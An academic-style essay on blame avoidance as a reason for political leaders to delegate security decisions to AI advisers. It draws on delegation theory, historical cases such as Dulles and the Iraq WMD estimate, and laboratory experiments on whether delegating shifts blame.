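# Blame avoidance as a motive for delegating security decisions to AI

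## What blame-driven delegation means when the adviser is an AI

Office-holders who expect a decision to end badly have a reason to let somebody else make it. Political scientists call this blame avoidance, a term that covers any act that reduces the blame a person expects to bear. Since the work of Morris Fiorina and Kent Weaver in the 1980s, they have used it to explain why governments delegate. Office-holders have usually delegated such decisions to a subordinate, an expert commission or an independent agency. Governments now also use artificial intelligence to assess threats and plan military operations, so office-holders can delegate to a machine as well.

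In a hypothetical case, a head of government receives an AI system's assessment, based on satellite images, intercepted messages and reports of troop movements, that there is a 90 per cent chance a neighbouring state will attack within three days. She orders a strike on the neighbour's airfields, and several hundred people die. Some weeks later, captured orders show that the troops were on exercise and about to go home. People have already tried forecasting of this general kind. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, mention reported tests by the consultancy Rhombus Power and by contractors working with US special forces.

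A leader who orders a strike because an AI predicted an attack can later blame the system. She can add that it had been right before, and that nobody would have forgiven a leader who ignored such a warning and lost a city. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US defence institute, Filler calls an algorithm in this position a "synthetic scapegoat". A confident prediction of attack lets the leader feel that technology compelled the strike, although she still had the authority to refuse it.

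Her critics can answer that she approved the system, treated a forecast as sufficient grounds for killing people, and gave the order. Filler agrees with them, on the principle that responsibility follows authority, and points to the US Navy, which relieves a captain of command after a negligent collision even if the captain was asleep in the cabin. That may well be the right rule for deciding who ought to answer for the strike, but voters, legislators and courts may not follow it when they decide whom to punish.

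### The terms

A principal is someone with the authority to decide, and an agent is someone who acts on the principal's behalf. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) quotes a standard political science definition of delegation as "a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent". The head of government in the example is a principal in relation to her staff and her machines. She is also an agent of a parliament and an electorate, which is why she has reason to fear blame.

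Scholars differ on whether taking advice counts as delegation. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, require a formal act of public law that transfers authority to make policy, which would exclude an AI that only advises. Bradley and Kelley include research and advice among the kinds of authority that states can grant, and treat the binding force of the result as a matter of degree. Their broader definition is more useful for studying blame, because an adviser with no formal power can still determine the decision. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) notes that AI systems deployed alongside humans may be the decision-makers in practice. Reliance on advice is still worth distinguishing from full delegation, which gives another person, body or machine the power to make the decision. It is a weaker form, in which the leader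 keeps the power to say no, and her critics will point out that she could have used it.

Blame, responsibility and accountability are easy to confuse. In ordinary English, to blame someone is to say or think that they did wrong or are responsible for something bad (dictionary definition cited in Balzacq and Rousseau 2020). For a politician, blame matters as the public, political or legal penalty that others impose on her for the outcome. Responsibility concerns whether she deserves that penalty. Accountability is an institutional relation, and *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) gives the definition that best suits this case. An actor must explain and justify her conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; and the actor may face consequences. Publishing the AI's assessment would therefore provide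 only transparency, unless some body could also question the leader about it and penalise her for a poor answer.

Responsibility, blame and accountability don't always go together. A leader may be responsible for a disaster but escape blame because the public accepts her excuse. Or the press may blame her harshly, but she never has to account for her decision because the only committee with access to the secret file declines to meet. Philosophers also disagree about whether machines create a "responsibility gap", in which no person fairly bears responsibility for a harm, but people will keep blaming someone either way.

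### Adviser, executor, automatic rule

How much cover an AI can offer depends on the job the leader gave it.

An AI adviser assesses a situation or recommends an action, and a human formally decides. The system in the example has this role, as do the decision-support systems that Erskine and Miller describe, where people still make the final decision on whether to go to war. If the decision turns out badly, leaders can say that the advice was bad, as they have long said about their intelligence services.

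As an executor, the system carries out an order a human has given, for instance by finding and attacking a specified class of target within a specified area. The leader can deny responsibility for how the machine carried out the order, such as hitting the wrong building, but can hardly disown the decision to attack. In Filler's view, a commander who sets the parameters has delegated execution but kept the responsibility.

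An automatic rule goes further, because the government decides in advance that the system will respond under certain conditions without asking anyone. Erskine and Miller's examples are automated replies to cyberattacks and encounters between autonomous vehicles at sea or in the air, which could start a war that no one chose at the time. It is then almost true that nobody decided to attack at that moment, and critics have to blame whoever approved the rule, who may have since left office.

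Regulators have given the least attention to AI's role as an adviser. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but omits systems that analyse intelligence, propose targets or rank courses of action. They argue that this omission rests on the flawed presumption that such systems preserve human judgement. The omission also leaves leaders and critics with more to argue about in the adviser role than in any other, because a human formally makes the decision but may exercise little judgement in doing so.

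### Before the decision and after the failure

A leader may choose an AI so that she has something to blame if things go wrong, or she may cite it as an excuse afterwards, once an inquiry has opened.

A leader who blames an AI system after a failure did not necessarily adopt it for that purpose. A defence minister who bought a forecasting system for its accuracy may not notice that she can also blame it until a forecast fails. Another minister may buy one for cover and never need it, in which case no one learns why she bought it. Adopting the system early does help a leader use it as an excuse later, since she can hardly invent an adviser after the event. But if a strike stops a real invasion, a leader who has publicized the system's part in it has to share the credit.

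Writers on algorithms have names for both moments, though they do not always separate them. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) adopts the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect act. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revives the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's older phrase, the computer as scapegoat, and adds that people may direct blame away from themselves and their firms deliberately or inadvertently. Circumstances can also shift attention to an AI. The national-security site Lawfare reported that after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, a recent quarrel between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic set off speculation about the company's model.

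### The other reasons to delegate

A leader who relies on an AI may have motives other than avoiding blame. Thatcher and Stone Sweet list four common reasons why principals create agents: to make promises credible, to obtain expertise, to make rules more efficiently, and to avoid blame for unpopular policies. The first three also have counterparts when leaders delegate security decisions to AI.

Expertise is the most obvious reason to delegate. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues find it unsurprising that military leaders want decision-support systems to help them make better decisions, and a machine that detects patterns in more data than any staff could read is clearly appealing. Efficiency is another reason, and it includes both speed and workload. Filler describes US planners' fear that hesitation will become a liability against an adversary with faster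 decision cycles, and Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes workflows in which AI, ideally, frees people's time. Commitment is a poor explanation for buying an AI adviser that the leader can ignore. A government that wants an enemy to believe it will retaliate might instead use an automatic rule to bind itself to do so.

Thatcher and Stone Sweet warn that the reasons for delegating may overlap or even coincide, which makes the blame motive hard to identify. Leaders do not announce it, and much of the record on security decisions is secret. A leader who follows a false warning may also simply have trusted the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. From outside, trust and self-protection look the same because in both cases the leader did what the system recommended.

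One sign that leaders delegate to avoid blame is that they delegate more when somebody can punish them. The value of an expert forecast does not depend on whether a parliament will later hold hearings, so if leaders use an AI more when they expect hearings, blame is a likely reason. But leaders who face punishment also have more reason to be right, and may use the AI because they think it will help them decide correctly.

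Another sign of blame avoidance is that leaders delegate the decisions most likely to bring blame and keep the ones that bring credit. If a government lets an algorithm choose which towns lose their air defence, while ministers personally announce which towns gain it, a need for expertise does not explain the pattern very well. This evidence is limited because decisions that attract blame also tend to be hard, and people want help with hard decisions.

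The strongest sign that a leader delegates to avoid blame is probably that she accepts worse performance. Suppose her human analysts are wrong in 20 warnings out of 100 and the AI in 25, but she receives 10 units of blame for a mistake if she relied on the analysts and only 6 if she relied on the AI. Her expected blame per warning is then 0.20 × 10 = 2 with the analysts and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 with the AI. A leader who wants to minimize blame would choose the AI even though the analysts are more accurate. Researchers call this a defensive decision, meaning a choice she thinks is not the best one but finds easier to defend if it fails. To attribute her choice to blame avoidance, one also has to show that she knew the AI was worse and was not trading accuracy for speed or a lighter workload.

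Those numbers are hard to get in real security decisions. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, observe that there are few historical decisions to go to war on which to train a system, and that when a government bases a pre-emptive strike on an AI's reading of troop movements, the reading is nearly impossible to prove wrong. The captured orders in the example were a lucky find. Usually the strike destroys the evidence of what would have happened without it, so the leader may need no excuse. Experiments have an advantage because the experimenter can fix how good the adviser is and vary only who gets punished.

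### How an AI differs from a human scapegoat

When an intelligence chief resigns over a false warning, the public sees someone punished. An AI is harder to punish. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds it unclear how anyone could use conventional enforcement, such as fines or informal social sanctions, against an AI agent that has acted unsafely. A government can switch the system off or cancel the contract, but as far as anyone knows, the system loses nothing it cares about. This could work against the leader, because people who want a culprit and cannot punish the machine may blame the person who used it. Or they may find the machine's error so impersonal that they stop looking for a culprit. It would take evidence, not just reasoning, to tell which is more likely.

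A human scapegoat can also dispute the blame. The chief who resigned may tell a committee that she warned the prime minister about the weak evidence and that he told her to take the caveats out. An AI cannot testify about its motives like this. A language model will produce an explanation if asked, but *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists a tendency to induce false beliefs among the obstacles to supervising such systems. An AI can leave a record, though, and Filler argues that logs of the information considered and the options rejected may make it easier to hold a commander to account. A leader who picks a machine because it cannot testify may therefore find that it has left a detailed record, provided that someone designed it to keep one and that the inquiry can read it.

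An AI adviser comes from a vendor, and often several firms and offices are involved. Müller and colleagues distinguish the developers who build a system, the users who rely on it, and the integrators who fit it into an existing organisation. After a failure, they say, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators. The leader will prefer to blame the design, while the vendor will prefer to blame the user and has lawyers to argue its case. The leader's account may be partly true, although she or someone under her agreed to depend on the vendor. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes how dependence on outside vendors and standardised tools reduces a public authority's control over the systems it uses.

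Private law has begun to address similar disputes. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* notes that a principal who fails to supervise an agent can be directly liable for that failure, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a proposal under which developer and deployer may both count as principals and share liability. These doctrines fit a head of government badly, since few courts will hear a negligence claim about a decision to go to war. But an opposition could make a similar argument politically, asking why nobody checked a false warning even if it cannot show that the leader wanted one.

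Developers often state an AI system's error rate, but no one expects such a figure for an intelligence chief. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues that once a system performs within its stated margin of error, people can treat that margin as a fixed property of the machine and blame the machine for errors within it, even though humans chose to accept the margin. For example, if a system forecasts a 90 per cent chance of an attack and none comes, the leader can say that this was the one time in ten and that the system still performed as stated.

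All of this makes an AI a possible, if strange, scapegoat, but doesn't show that it is an effective one. Whether blame moves from the leader to the machine, or to the firm that made it, is a separate question from whether leaders act as if it does. Leaders who misjudge the public might delegate to an AI to avoid blame and be blamed anyway. Or delegating might reduce blame, but leaders might still make the decisions themselves because they want the credit or trust their own judgement more. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) noted that political scientists had discussed the shifting of responsibility for decades, but that evidence was still lacking on whether artificial agents weaken or strengthen the motive for it.

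## How political science came to explain delegation as blame-shifting

Advice on letting other people take the blame is much older than political science. In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli told rulers to leave unpopular measures to others and to hand out favours themselves. He admired the French kings for having a court, the parlement, that could restrain the nobles without turning them against the king. He also described how Cesare Borgia, after conquering the lawless Romagna, gave full powers there to a harsh governor, Remirro de Orco, who pacified the region and made himself hated. Borgia kept the province but had Remirro killed and left his body, cut in two, in the square at Cesena, so the people saw someone punished for the cruelty.

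Four centuries later, the American political scientist Pendleton Herring turned a milder version of this idea into a principle of good government. As Hart (1995) summarizes it in a review of *Presidential Lightning Rods*, Herring argued in *Presidential Leadership* (1940) that presidents should not bear the whole burden of the grievances that build up from minor defeats, and that lesser officials should answer for particular policies so that the president keeps the authority to lead. Machiavelli advised rulers on how to stay in power, but in Herring's view the public may also gain, because a president worn down by small failures will be less able to act in a large crisis.

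### Lightning rods

Ellis (1994), in *Presidential Lightning Rods*, adopted Herring's view and looked for cases in which subordinates had protected a president. Good examples were scarce, although everyone in Washington seemed to believe in such people. H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff, reportedly boasted that "every president needs a son of a bitch, and I'm Nixon's". Ellis's strict definition requires a subordinate to draw criticism away from the president, not merely attract it. Hart counts only two people in the book who fully meet it: Ezra Taft Benson, Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, and Nixon, Eisenhower's vice president.

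The book also covers Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, but he is a less clear case. An uproar in January 1956 over an interview in *Life* magazine helps to explain why. Dulles described three occasions, over Korea, Indochina and Formosa (now Taiwan), when the United States had come close to war and, he said, had kept the peace by being ready to fight. In June 1953, according to Time's *Uproar Over a Brink*, he had warned China through India's prime minister that the United States was prepared to attack bases in Manchuria with atomic weapons. He considered it a necessary art to get to the verge of war without going over it.

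Dulles also said that all this had taken more courage from the president than from him, because "his was the ultimate decision" and a secretary of state had only to recommend. A leader and an AI adviser would divide the work in the same way, with the AI recommending and the leader deciding. The critics took little notice of this and, Time reported, concentrated on the passages in which Dulles seemed to be steering towards the brink himself. The Democratic Party's chairman, Paul Butler, called the article a partisan effort to "glorify" Dulles, and the magazine's editor-in-chief, Henry Luce, took responsibility for its wording, according to a news agency report headed *"Brink of War" Article*. Eisenhower did not distance himself but called Dulles the best secretary of state he had ever seen, as Rovere (1956) noted that week in *Which Dulles?*, and he won re-election easily in November.

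Dulles certainly drew criticism, but it is less certain that Eisenhower would have drawn it otherwise. Democrats may have attacked the secretary of state because they saw little to gain from attacking a popular president in an election year, in which case Eisenhower's popularity, not Dulles, protected him. Ellis warns that talk of lightning rods suggests the president planned everything, and that it hides his opponents' calculations. There may also have been less blame to deflect than the criticism implied. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* points out that neither man suffered politically at home when Washington stood aside during the East German rising of 1953 and the Hungarian one of 1956, even though Dulles had talked of liberation.

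### Why legislatures create agencies

A president has to find lightning rods among existing posts, but a legislature can create a new body to take the blame. Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, asked when and why legislatures do this. If the US Congress wants to change how railways or factories behave, it can write a detailed law for the courts to enforce or set up a regulatory agency to work out the rules. Fiorina thought the usual scholarly explanations for choosing an agency, the complexity of modern problems and legislators' lack of time, were mostly rationalizations, because politicians manage to master complex subjects when they have a reason to.

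One of his alternatives starts with a legislator who knows exactly whom a regulation will help and whom it will hurt. Say that it would bring her credit worth C from the winners and blame worth B from the losers. If she votes for a detailed law, everyone can see what she did, and she receives C − B. If she votes for an agency, people attribute part of the result to the agency. She keeps only a share c of the credit and a share b of the blame, and receives cC − bB. She does better with the agency when

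(1 − b)B > (1 − c)C,

that is, when the blame she sheds is worth more than the credit she gives up.

Suppose, for example, that a legislator expects credit of C = 10 and blame of B = 8 from a regulation, so a detailed law leaves her with 2. If delegating to an agency lets her keep 70 per cent of the credit and only 40 per cent of the blame, she gets 7 − 3.2 = 3.8 and will prefer to delegate. But if the agency takes half of each, she gets 5 − 4 = 1 and will prefer the law. When credit and blame shift in equal proportion, she gains from delegating only if the regulation brings her more blame than credit. Fiorina concluded from this that wide support in Congress for a new agency might be a reason to doubt the benefits of the regulation.

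How much blame and credit a legislator loses by delegating depends on who is paying attention. Suppose a regulation protects trucking companies from new competitors. The companies have an association and lobbyists, and they know whom in Congress to thank. Their customers each pay slightly more, and if they notice at all, they are likely to complain about the agency. Delegation then hides the legislator's responsibility for the costs and leaves her nearly all the credit. If the losers are organised instead, delegation won't hide her responsibility, because they will find out who voted for what. She might then do better with a precise law that at least lets the scattered winners see what she did for them.

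The Clean Air Act of 1970 is a favourite example of legislators disguising costs. Congress promised healthy air by fixed deadlines and left the Environmental Protection Agency to find the means. The agency could not meet the deadlines without measures such as taking most cars off the road in southern California. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of such agencies, legislators then blamed the agency both for missing the deadlines and for the burdens it imposed. A legislator can also benefit from an agency's mistakes if voters reward her more for fixing problems than for preventing them, because she can wait for the agency to make a mistake and then step in on her constituents' behalf. *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power* (Stephenson, 2006) includes this possibility among the standard explanations for delegation.

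Fiorina's article surveyed possible explanations for delegation, most of them compatible with one another, and did not claim that blame explains delegation in general. He wrote that such a paper "does not lend itself to conclusions". The earlier working paper, Fiorina (1981), gave four possible reasons for delegating. Legislators might want to escape the burdens of direct regulation, believe that agencies are simply better at it, hold an ideology that favours administrators, or be unsure how the regulation will work out.

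Fiorina then gave uncertainty a larger role. In the 1982 article he treated an agency as a lottery, whose decisions a legislator could not predict, and a court as predictable. A legislator far from getting what she wanted would gamble on the agency. Critics objected that this required an odd attitude to risk, and Fiorina dropped it in a 1986 paper on legislators' uncertainty, which treated courts as a lottery too. He now assumed that court decisions would scatter evenly around the median legislator's position, while agency decisions would lean to one side. Legislators far from the median who expected the agency to lean their way would support it most strongly, and those at the other extreme would oppose it. As Stephenson observes, uncertainty contributes little to this result, since legislators respond mainly to where they expect the agency's decisions to fall on average.

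The 1986 paper therefore offers a reason to delegate that does not involve blame. A legislator may hand over a decision because she expects the agent to decide as she would. A hawkish defence minister might likewise prefer an AI warning system tuned to raise the alarm early, even if nobody could punish him for a mistake.

### Voters who remember losses

In the 1982 calculation, a unit of blame hurts a politician as much as a unit of credit helps. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that blame hurts more. Voters have a negativity bias, meaning they react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, and politicians know it. Weaver could cite research on elections, including a study by Howard Bloom and Douglas Price of how recessions hurt a president's party more than booms help it. He could also cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people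 generally weigh losses more heavily than gains.

The legislator whose agency absorbed half of the credit and half of the blame preferred to write the detailed law, which left her with 2, rather than delegate, which left her with 1. If voters count each unit of loss twice, her blame under the detailed law rises from 8 to 16. Writing the law now leaves her with 10 − 16 = −6 and delegating leaves her with 5 − 8 = −3, so she delegates. The policy and the agency have not changed, and she may even believe that the policy does more good than harm.

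In Weaver's account, politicians claim credit when constituents stand to gain much and lose little, and are free to pursue whatever they consider good policy when neither gains nor losses are large. When losses are large, they try to avoid blame, and negativity bias leads them to do so even if the gains are large too. Decisions about war often fall into this last group, though a government that expects a quick and popular victory may want its leader to get the credit.

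Weaver lists eight ways of avoiding blame. His examples come mostly from domestic policy, but each has a plausible counterpart in security.

| Strategy | What the politician does | Example from security policy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keeps a costly choice from coming up | In 1947 Clement Attlee took the decision to build a British atomic bomb to a small committee of ministers and not to the full cabinet. |
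| Redefine the issue | Recasts the choice so that the losses are harder to see | In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that US operations in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" and could continue without its approval. |
| Throw good money after bad | Spends more to put off a visible loss | Daniel Ellsberg, in an essay that Weaver cites, argued that successive US presidents did just enough in Vietnam to avoid losing it on their watch. |
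| Pass the buck | Makes someone else choose | In 2013 Barack Obama asked Congress to vote on whether to strike Syria after a chemical attack. |
| Find a scapegoat | Blames someone else for the outcome | After Pearl Harbor the Roosevelt administration removed the commanders in Hawaii, and a commission accused both of dereliction of duty. |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Joins the popular side once it is clear which side that is | Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in 1964 with two dissenting votes, and repealed it after the Vietnam War had become unpopular. |
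| Circle the wagons | Spreads the decision over as many people as possible | In 1955 Eisenhower asked Congress for authority to defend Formosa by force, although he claimed to have much of that authority already. |
| "Stop me before I kill again" | Gives up his or her own discretion | In 1988 Congress let a commission decide which military bases to close, and kept only the power to reject the whole list. |

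These politicians may have had other motives. Attlee wanted secrecy, and Obama may have sincerely thought that Congress ought to decide. The last strategy is perhaps the most surprising because it means giving up chances to claim credit. Members of Congress who could no longer rescue the local base lost the chance to take credit for saving it, but they also escaped the anger of everyone whose base closed. An automatic rule for retaliation would likewise deprive a head of government of the chance to take credit for restraint in a crisis.

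### Foxes and lions

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, later sorted such behaviour into three groups in *The Blame Game* (2011). Policy strategies reduce the risk of blame by changing what an organisation does, for instance by having it follow a fixed routine. Agency strategies change who does it, through delegation or shared responsibility. Presentational strategies change what people think about it, through excuses, justifications and spin. One AI system can serve all three purposes. A ministry follows a policy strategy if it always acts when the system's estimate passes a fixed threshold, and an agency strategy if it lets the system assess threats that analysts used to assess. The minister follows a presentational strategy by telling reporters that the computer predicted an invasion.

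In *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) examined the difference between avoiding blame before a decision and after a failure. They compared an office-holder who prepares for blame to Machiavelli's fox, which recognises traps, and one already caught in a scandal to his lion, which frightens wolves. The two forms depend on different probabilities. Let p be the chance that an event attracts blame, q the chance that the blame then has consequences for the office-holder, such as resignation, and L her loss if it does. Her expected loss is p × q × L. With p = 0.5, q = 0.4 and L = 100, it is 20.

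A fox can reduce p by keeping the matter quiet and q by involving someone else in advance. If an expert panel cuts q from 0.4 to 0.2, her expected loss falls to 10, even though p is unchanged. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of officials who rely on expert commissions to back their decisions on early parole for potentially dangerous prisoners. By the time the lion has to fight, p no longer matters and only q can be reduced. It is then too late to delegate credibly, but the lion can still use information, rhetorical skill, popularity, powerful allies and anything the fox prepared earlier.

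An office-holder who prepares for blame in advance gives up some of the credit if things go well. During a scandal she has no such credit to lose, so she will use every defence she has. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect politicians to delegate most where crises are frequent and blame is severe. They acknowledge that this is hard to prove, because good preparation may prevent the scandal that would have revealed it. They suggest comparing policy areas with different risks of blame, or tracing an arrangement back to the people who set it up.

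### Why voters put up with it

If a politician sets up an agency to make unpopular decisions for her, voters could blame her for setting it up. Fiorina's calculation assumes, without explanation, that they do not. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz (2015), in *Democratic Rulemaking*, report an explanation from more recent theory by Justin Fox and Stuart Jordan. Voters often cannot tell whether a politician delegated for a good reason, such as the agency's expertise, or for a bad one. If eight delegations in ten were made for good reasons, punishing all ten would discourage the useful eight, so voters may prefer to punish none, including the two made for bad reasons. The same reasoning would protect a leader who says she relied on an AI because it was accurate.

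A rival politician could still expose the attempt to shift blame. Rivals often have little to gain from doing this with ordinary regulation, because each voter loses too little to care. But after a failed war, the losses are visible and the opposition has strong reason to investigate, so voters may learn more about why the leader delegated than they would in the case of a trucking regulation.

Evidence from legislation also complicates the theory. Lavertu (2013) examined significant US statutes from 1947 to 1992 and found more delegation on issues that usually receive little public attention. By one measure, statutes on these issues contained 48 per cent more delegating provisions than statutes on issues the public follows closely. If legislators delegated mainly to escape blame, one might expect the opposite, since they are more likely to be blamed when the public is paying attention. Defenders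 of the theory can answer that delegation hides responsibility best when public attention is low, or that attention lets legislators earn credit by settling the details themselves. Both answers are reasonable, but if the theory can explain either result, this one gives it little support. Postell (2023) complains more generally that much of the literature reduces delegation to a lack of expertise and a wish to shift responsibility for costs, which leaves out the institutions that encourage or restrain it.

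### When taking the blame works better

The theory also assumes that shifting blame helps the person who does it. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) tested this with survey experiments about elected executives after real and invented crises. The executive either accepted responsibility or put it on someone else. Executives who accepted the blame kept more public support than those who deflected it, because people thought better of them as leaders.

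John F. Kennedy's experience fits this finding. After a force of Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was disastrously defeated at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, Kennedy said publicly that he was the responsible officer of the government. His approval in the Gallup poll rose to 83 per cent, though Americans often rally to a president in a foreign crisis, so his candour may not fully explain the rise. Others also bore the consequences. Within a year, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and Richard Bissell, who had run the operation, had both left.

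Miller and Reeves therefore tell us more about what leaders should say after a crisis than about whether they gain from delegating beforehand. Their executives either accepted or deflected blame in words, which is a presentational strategy. An executive who has really delegated a decision may have a better excuse than one who merely points at somebody else. She may also be able to accept responsibility in general terms while her subordinates lose their jobs. Experiments on delegation itself, such as the one by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, address that part of the theory more directly. Even if deflecting blame fails, leaders may keep trying it, because politicians misjudge voters fairly often and many are reluctant to risk admitting fault.

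### The intelligence on Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated in a formal estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. The agencies had been wrong, and they received much of the official blame over the next two years. In July 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee reported that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the evidence. In 2005 a commission appointed by President George W. Bush concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements.

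Finding a scapegoat is the most visible of Weaver's strategies here, but Bush also passed much of the buck to his commission. Its mandate covered how the agencies had produced the intelligence, but not how his administration had used it. The Senate committee also put off the question of how the intelligence was used, and published its main findings on it only in 2008. Bush circled the wagons too. When Democrats accused him in 2005 of misleading the country, he replied that many of them had seen the same intelligence and voted for the war. Some of those Democrats had by then joined the growing number of Americans who thought the war was a mistake, which Weaver would call jumping on the bandwagon.

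There is much less sign here that anyone planned in advance to shift blame. Democratic senators on the intelligence committee, not the White House, requested the 2002 estimate, and the agencies wrote it in a few weeks. The administration had been making its case against Iraq for months and seems to have wanted intelligence mainly to persuade people. When the expected weapons were not found, it could blame the estimate. An investigator who inferred from that excuse that the administration had planned it would probably have been wrong.

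The agencies did not make perfect scapegoats either. George Tenet resigned as CIA director in 2004, and later that year Bush gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom. In his memoirs Tenet complained that officials had used his remark that the case was a "slam dunk" to blame him for a decision they had already made. In December 2005 Bush combined the two approaches that Miller and Reeves compare, saying that much of the intelligence had been wrong and that he was responsible for the decision to go to war. He had won re-election the year before, but his party lost both houses of Congress in 2006, when the war was going badly. Blaming the agencies may have delayed the political damage, but it is hard to say for how long, because voters were also judging the war itself.

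### From legislatures to leaders in a crisis

Negativity bias should also affect a leader deciding whether to act on an AI's warning. If anything, it should be stronger, since the losses in war include people's lives and a disaster avoided is hard to see. Good reasons for delegation are also hard to tell from bad ones here, and official secrecy makes this harder. Preparation matters here too, because a leader with three days to decide cannot set up an agency, but she can rely on a system that her government bought years ago.

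Other parts of the theory depend on there being a legislature. Congress has 535 members, and few voters know what any one of them did about a particular agency. Voters can much more easily identify a head of government. Alexander Hamilton defended a single president on these grounds in *Federalist* 70, in a passage that de Figueiredo and Stiglitz quote. With several people in charge, he wrote, blame "is shifted from one to another with so much dexterity" that the public cannot tell who is at fault. A legislator can also turn against an agency that voters see as the president's, but a prime minister who turns against her own government's warning system has to explain why her government was using it.

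The division between organised winners and scattered losers also fits security decisions poorly. Many of the people harmed by a mistaken strike live in another country and cannot vote against the leader who ordered it, while the families of her own dead soldiers will know whom to hold responsible. She also cannot wait, as a legislator might, for the agent to make mistakes and then win gratitude by fixing them. A legislature that creates an agency usually leaves later decisions to it, whereas a leader with an AI adviser still gives the order herself.

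## Laboratory tests of whether delegation moves blame, 2006 to 2015

Since Fiorina, theorists of delegation have assumed that voters blame a politician less for a harmful decision if her agent made it. Historical cases can rarely test this well, because nobody knows how much blame a politician who delegated would have received for deciding herself. In a laboratory, economists can compare the two cases directly. They can also give the delegate no expertise, which removes the best reason for delegating other than avoiding blame, and let participants take money from whoever they think deserves blame.

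Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, reported what they believed was the first clean test of whether delegation shifts blame, in sessions that began in Zurich in 2006. They had noticed that some firms sell protection from blame. A consultancy called the McShane Group advertised interim executives who would push through unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent boss could start without being resented. Management consultants can offer similar protection, though they only give advice.

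### Four players and twenty points

The researchers put students into anonymous groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to herself and a second player and leave 1 each for the other two, the receivers. In some versions she could also hand the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. He earned the same as she did under either split, so he had the same incentive to choose the unequal one.

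One receiver, drawn at random, could then pay 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the other players, dividing the deduction among them as he or she liked. All the receivers stated what they would do in every possible situation before learning what had happened. Bartling and Fischbacher could therefore compare how the same people reacted to an unfair first player and to an unfair delegate.

When the first player chose the unfair split herself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from her and 0.75 from the second player. When she delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 points from her and 3.96 from him. Delegating cut her punishment by about 69 per cent. In Fiorina's calculation a legislator who delegates keeps a share b of the blame, and here b was about 0.31.

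Receivers still punished the first player when she delegated and the second player chose unfairly. They took more from her in that case than they took from the second player when she made the unfair choice herself and he could do nothing about it. This seems reasonable, since she could have guaranteed the fair split and chose not to. Even so, first players did best by delegating. Although only 40 per cent of delegates chose the unfair split, first players who delegated could expect 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly.

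Bartling and Fischbacher also ran the game without punishment, to test whether people delegate to avoid it. In that version, 6 of 35 first players (17 per cent) delegated, and most of the others chose the unfair split themselves. When receivers could punish, 20 of 36 (56 per cent) delegated. The delegate knew nothing that the first player did not, so first players were not delegating more to get better advice, as real leaders who face punishment might.

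In 2010 the researchers had 96 students play ten rounds, with new groups each time, to test whether the effect would wear off. It did not, and receivers still took far less from first players who had delegated (0.86 points) than from those who had been unfair themselves (3.43). The share of first players who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five. They seem to have learned that delegating reduced the points they lost. However, because the groups changed every round, receivers could not recognise a habitual delegator, whereas voters might recognise a minister who always blames her advisers.

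Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, found the same pattern of punishment among American students who played online in 2020. In versions where receivers could give rewards instead of punishments, first players who chose the fair split themselves were rewarded more than those whose delegates chose it. Delegators therefore get less credit for a fair choice, as Fiorina's calculation assumes.

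### When a die decides

In 2007 Bartling and Fischbacher ran a version in which the first player could delegate the choice to a computerised die but not to a person. Everyone knew the die had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. The same share of human delegates had chosen the unfair split, although the players did not know this.

Receivers took 4.64 points from a first player who chose the unfair split herself and 2.98 from one who let a die choose it. Using the die therefore reduced her punishment by about 36 per cent, roughly half the reduction from using a human delegate. Fewer first players used the die (39 per cent) than had used a human delegate (56 per cent), but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. The experiment had no version with a die but no punishment, so it is unclear how many of those who used the die were trying to avoid blame.

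The blame that first players avoided by using the die did not move to anyone else. With a human delegate, receivers took about 5 points in total from the first two players whether the first player or the delegate had been unfair. With the die, the total fell from 4.99 points to 3.66, because receivers could not take points from a die and made up little of the difference by taking more from other players. A leader may not care whether blame moves or disappears, but the distinction matters to anyone who relies on punishment to discourage bad decisions.

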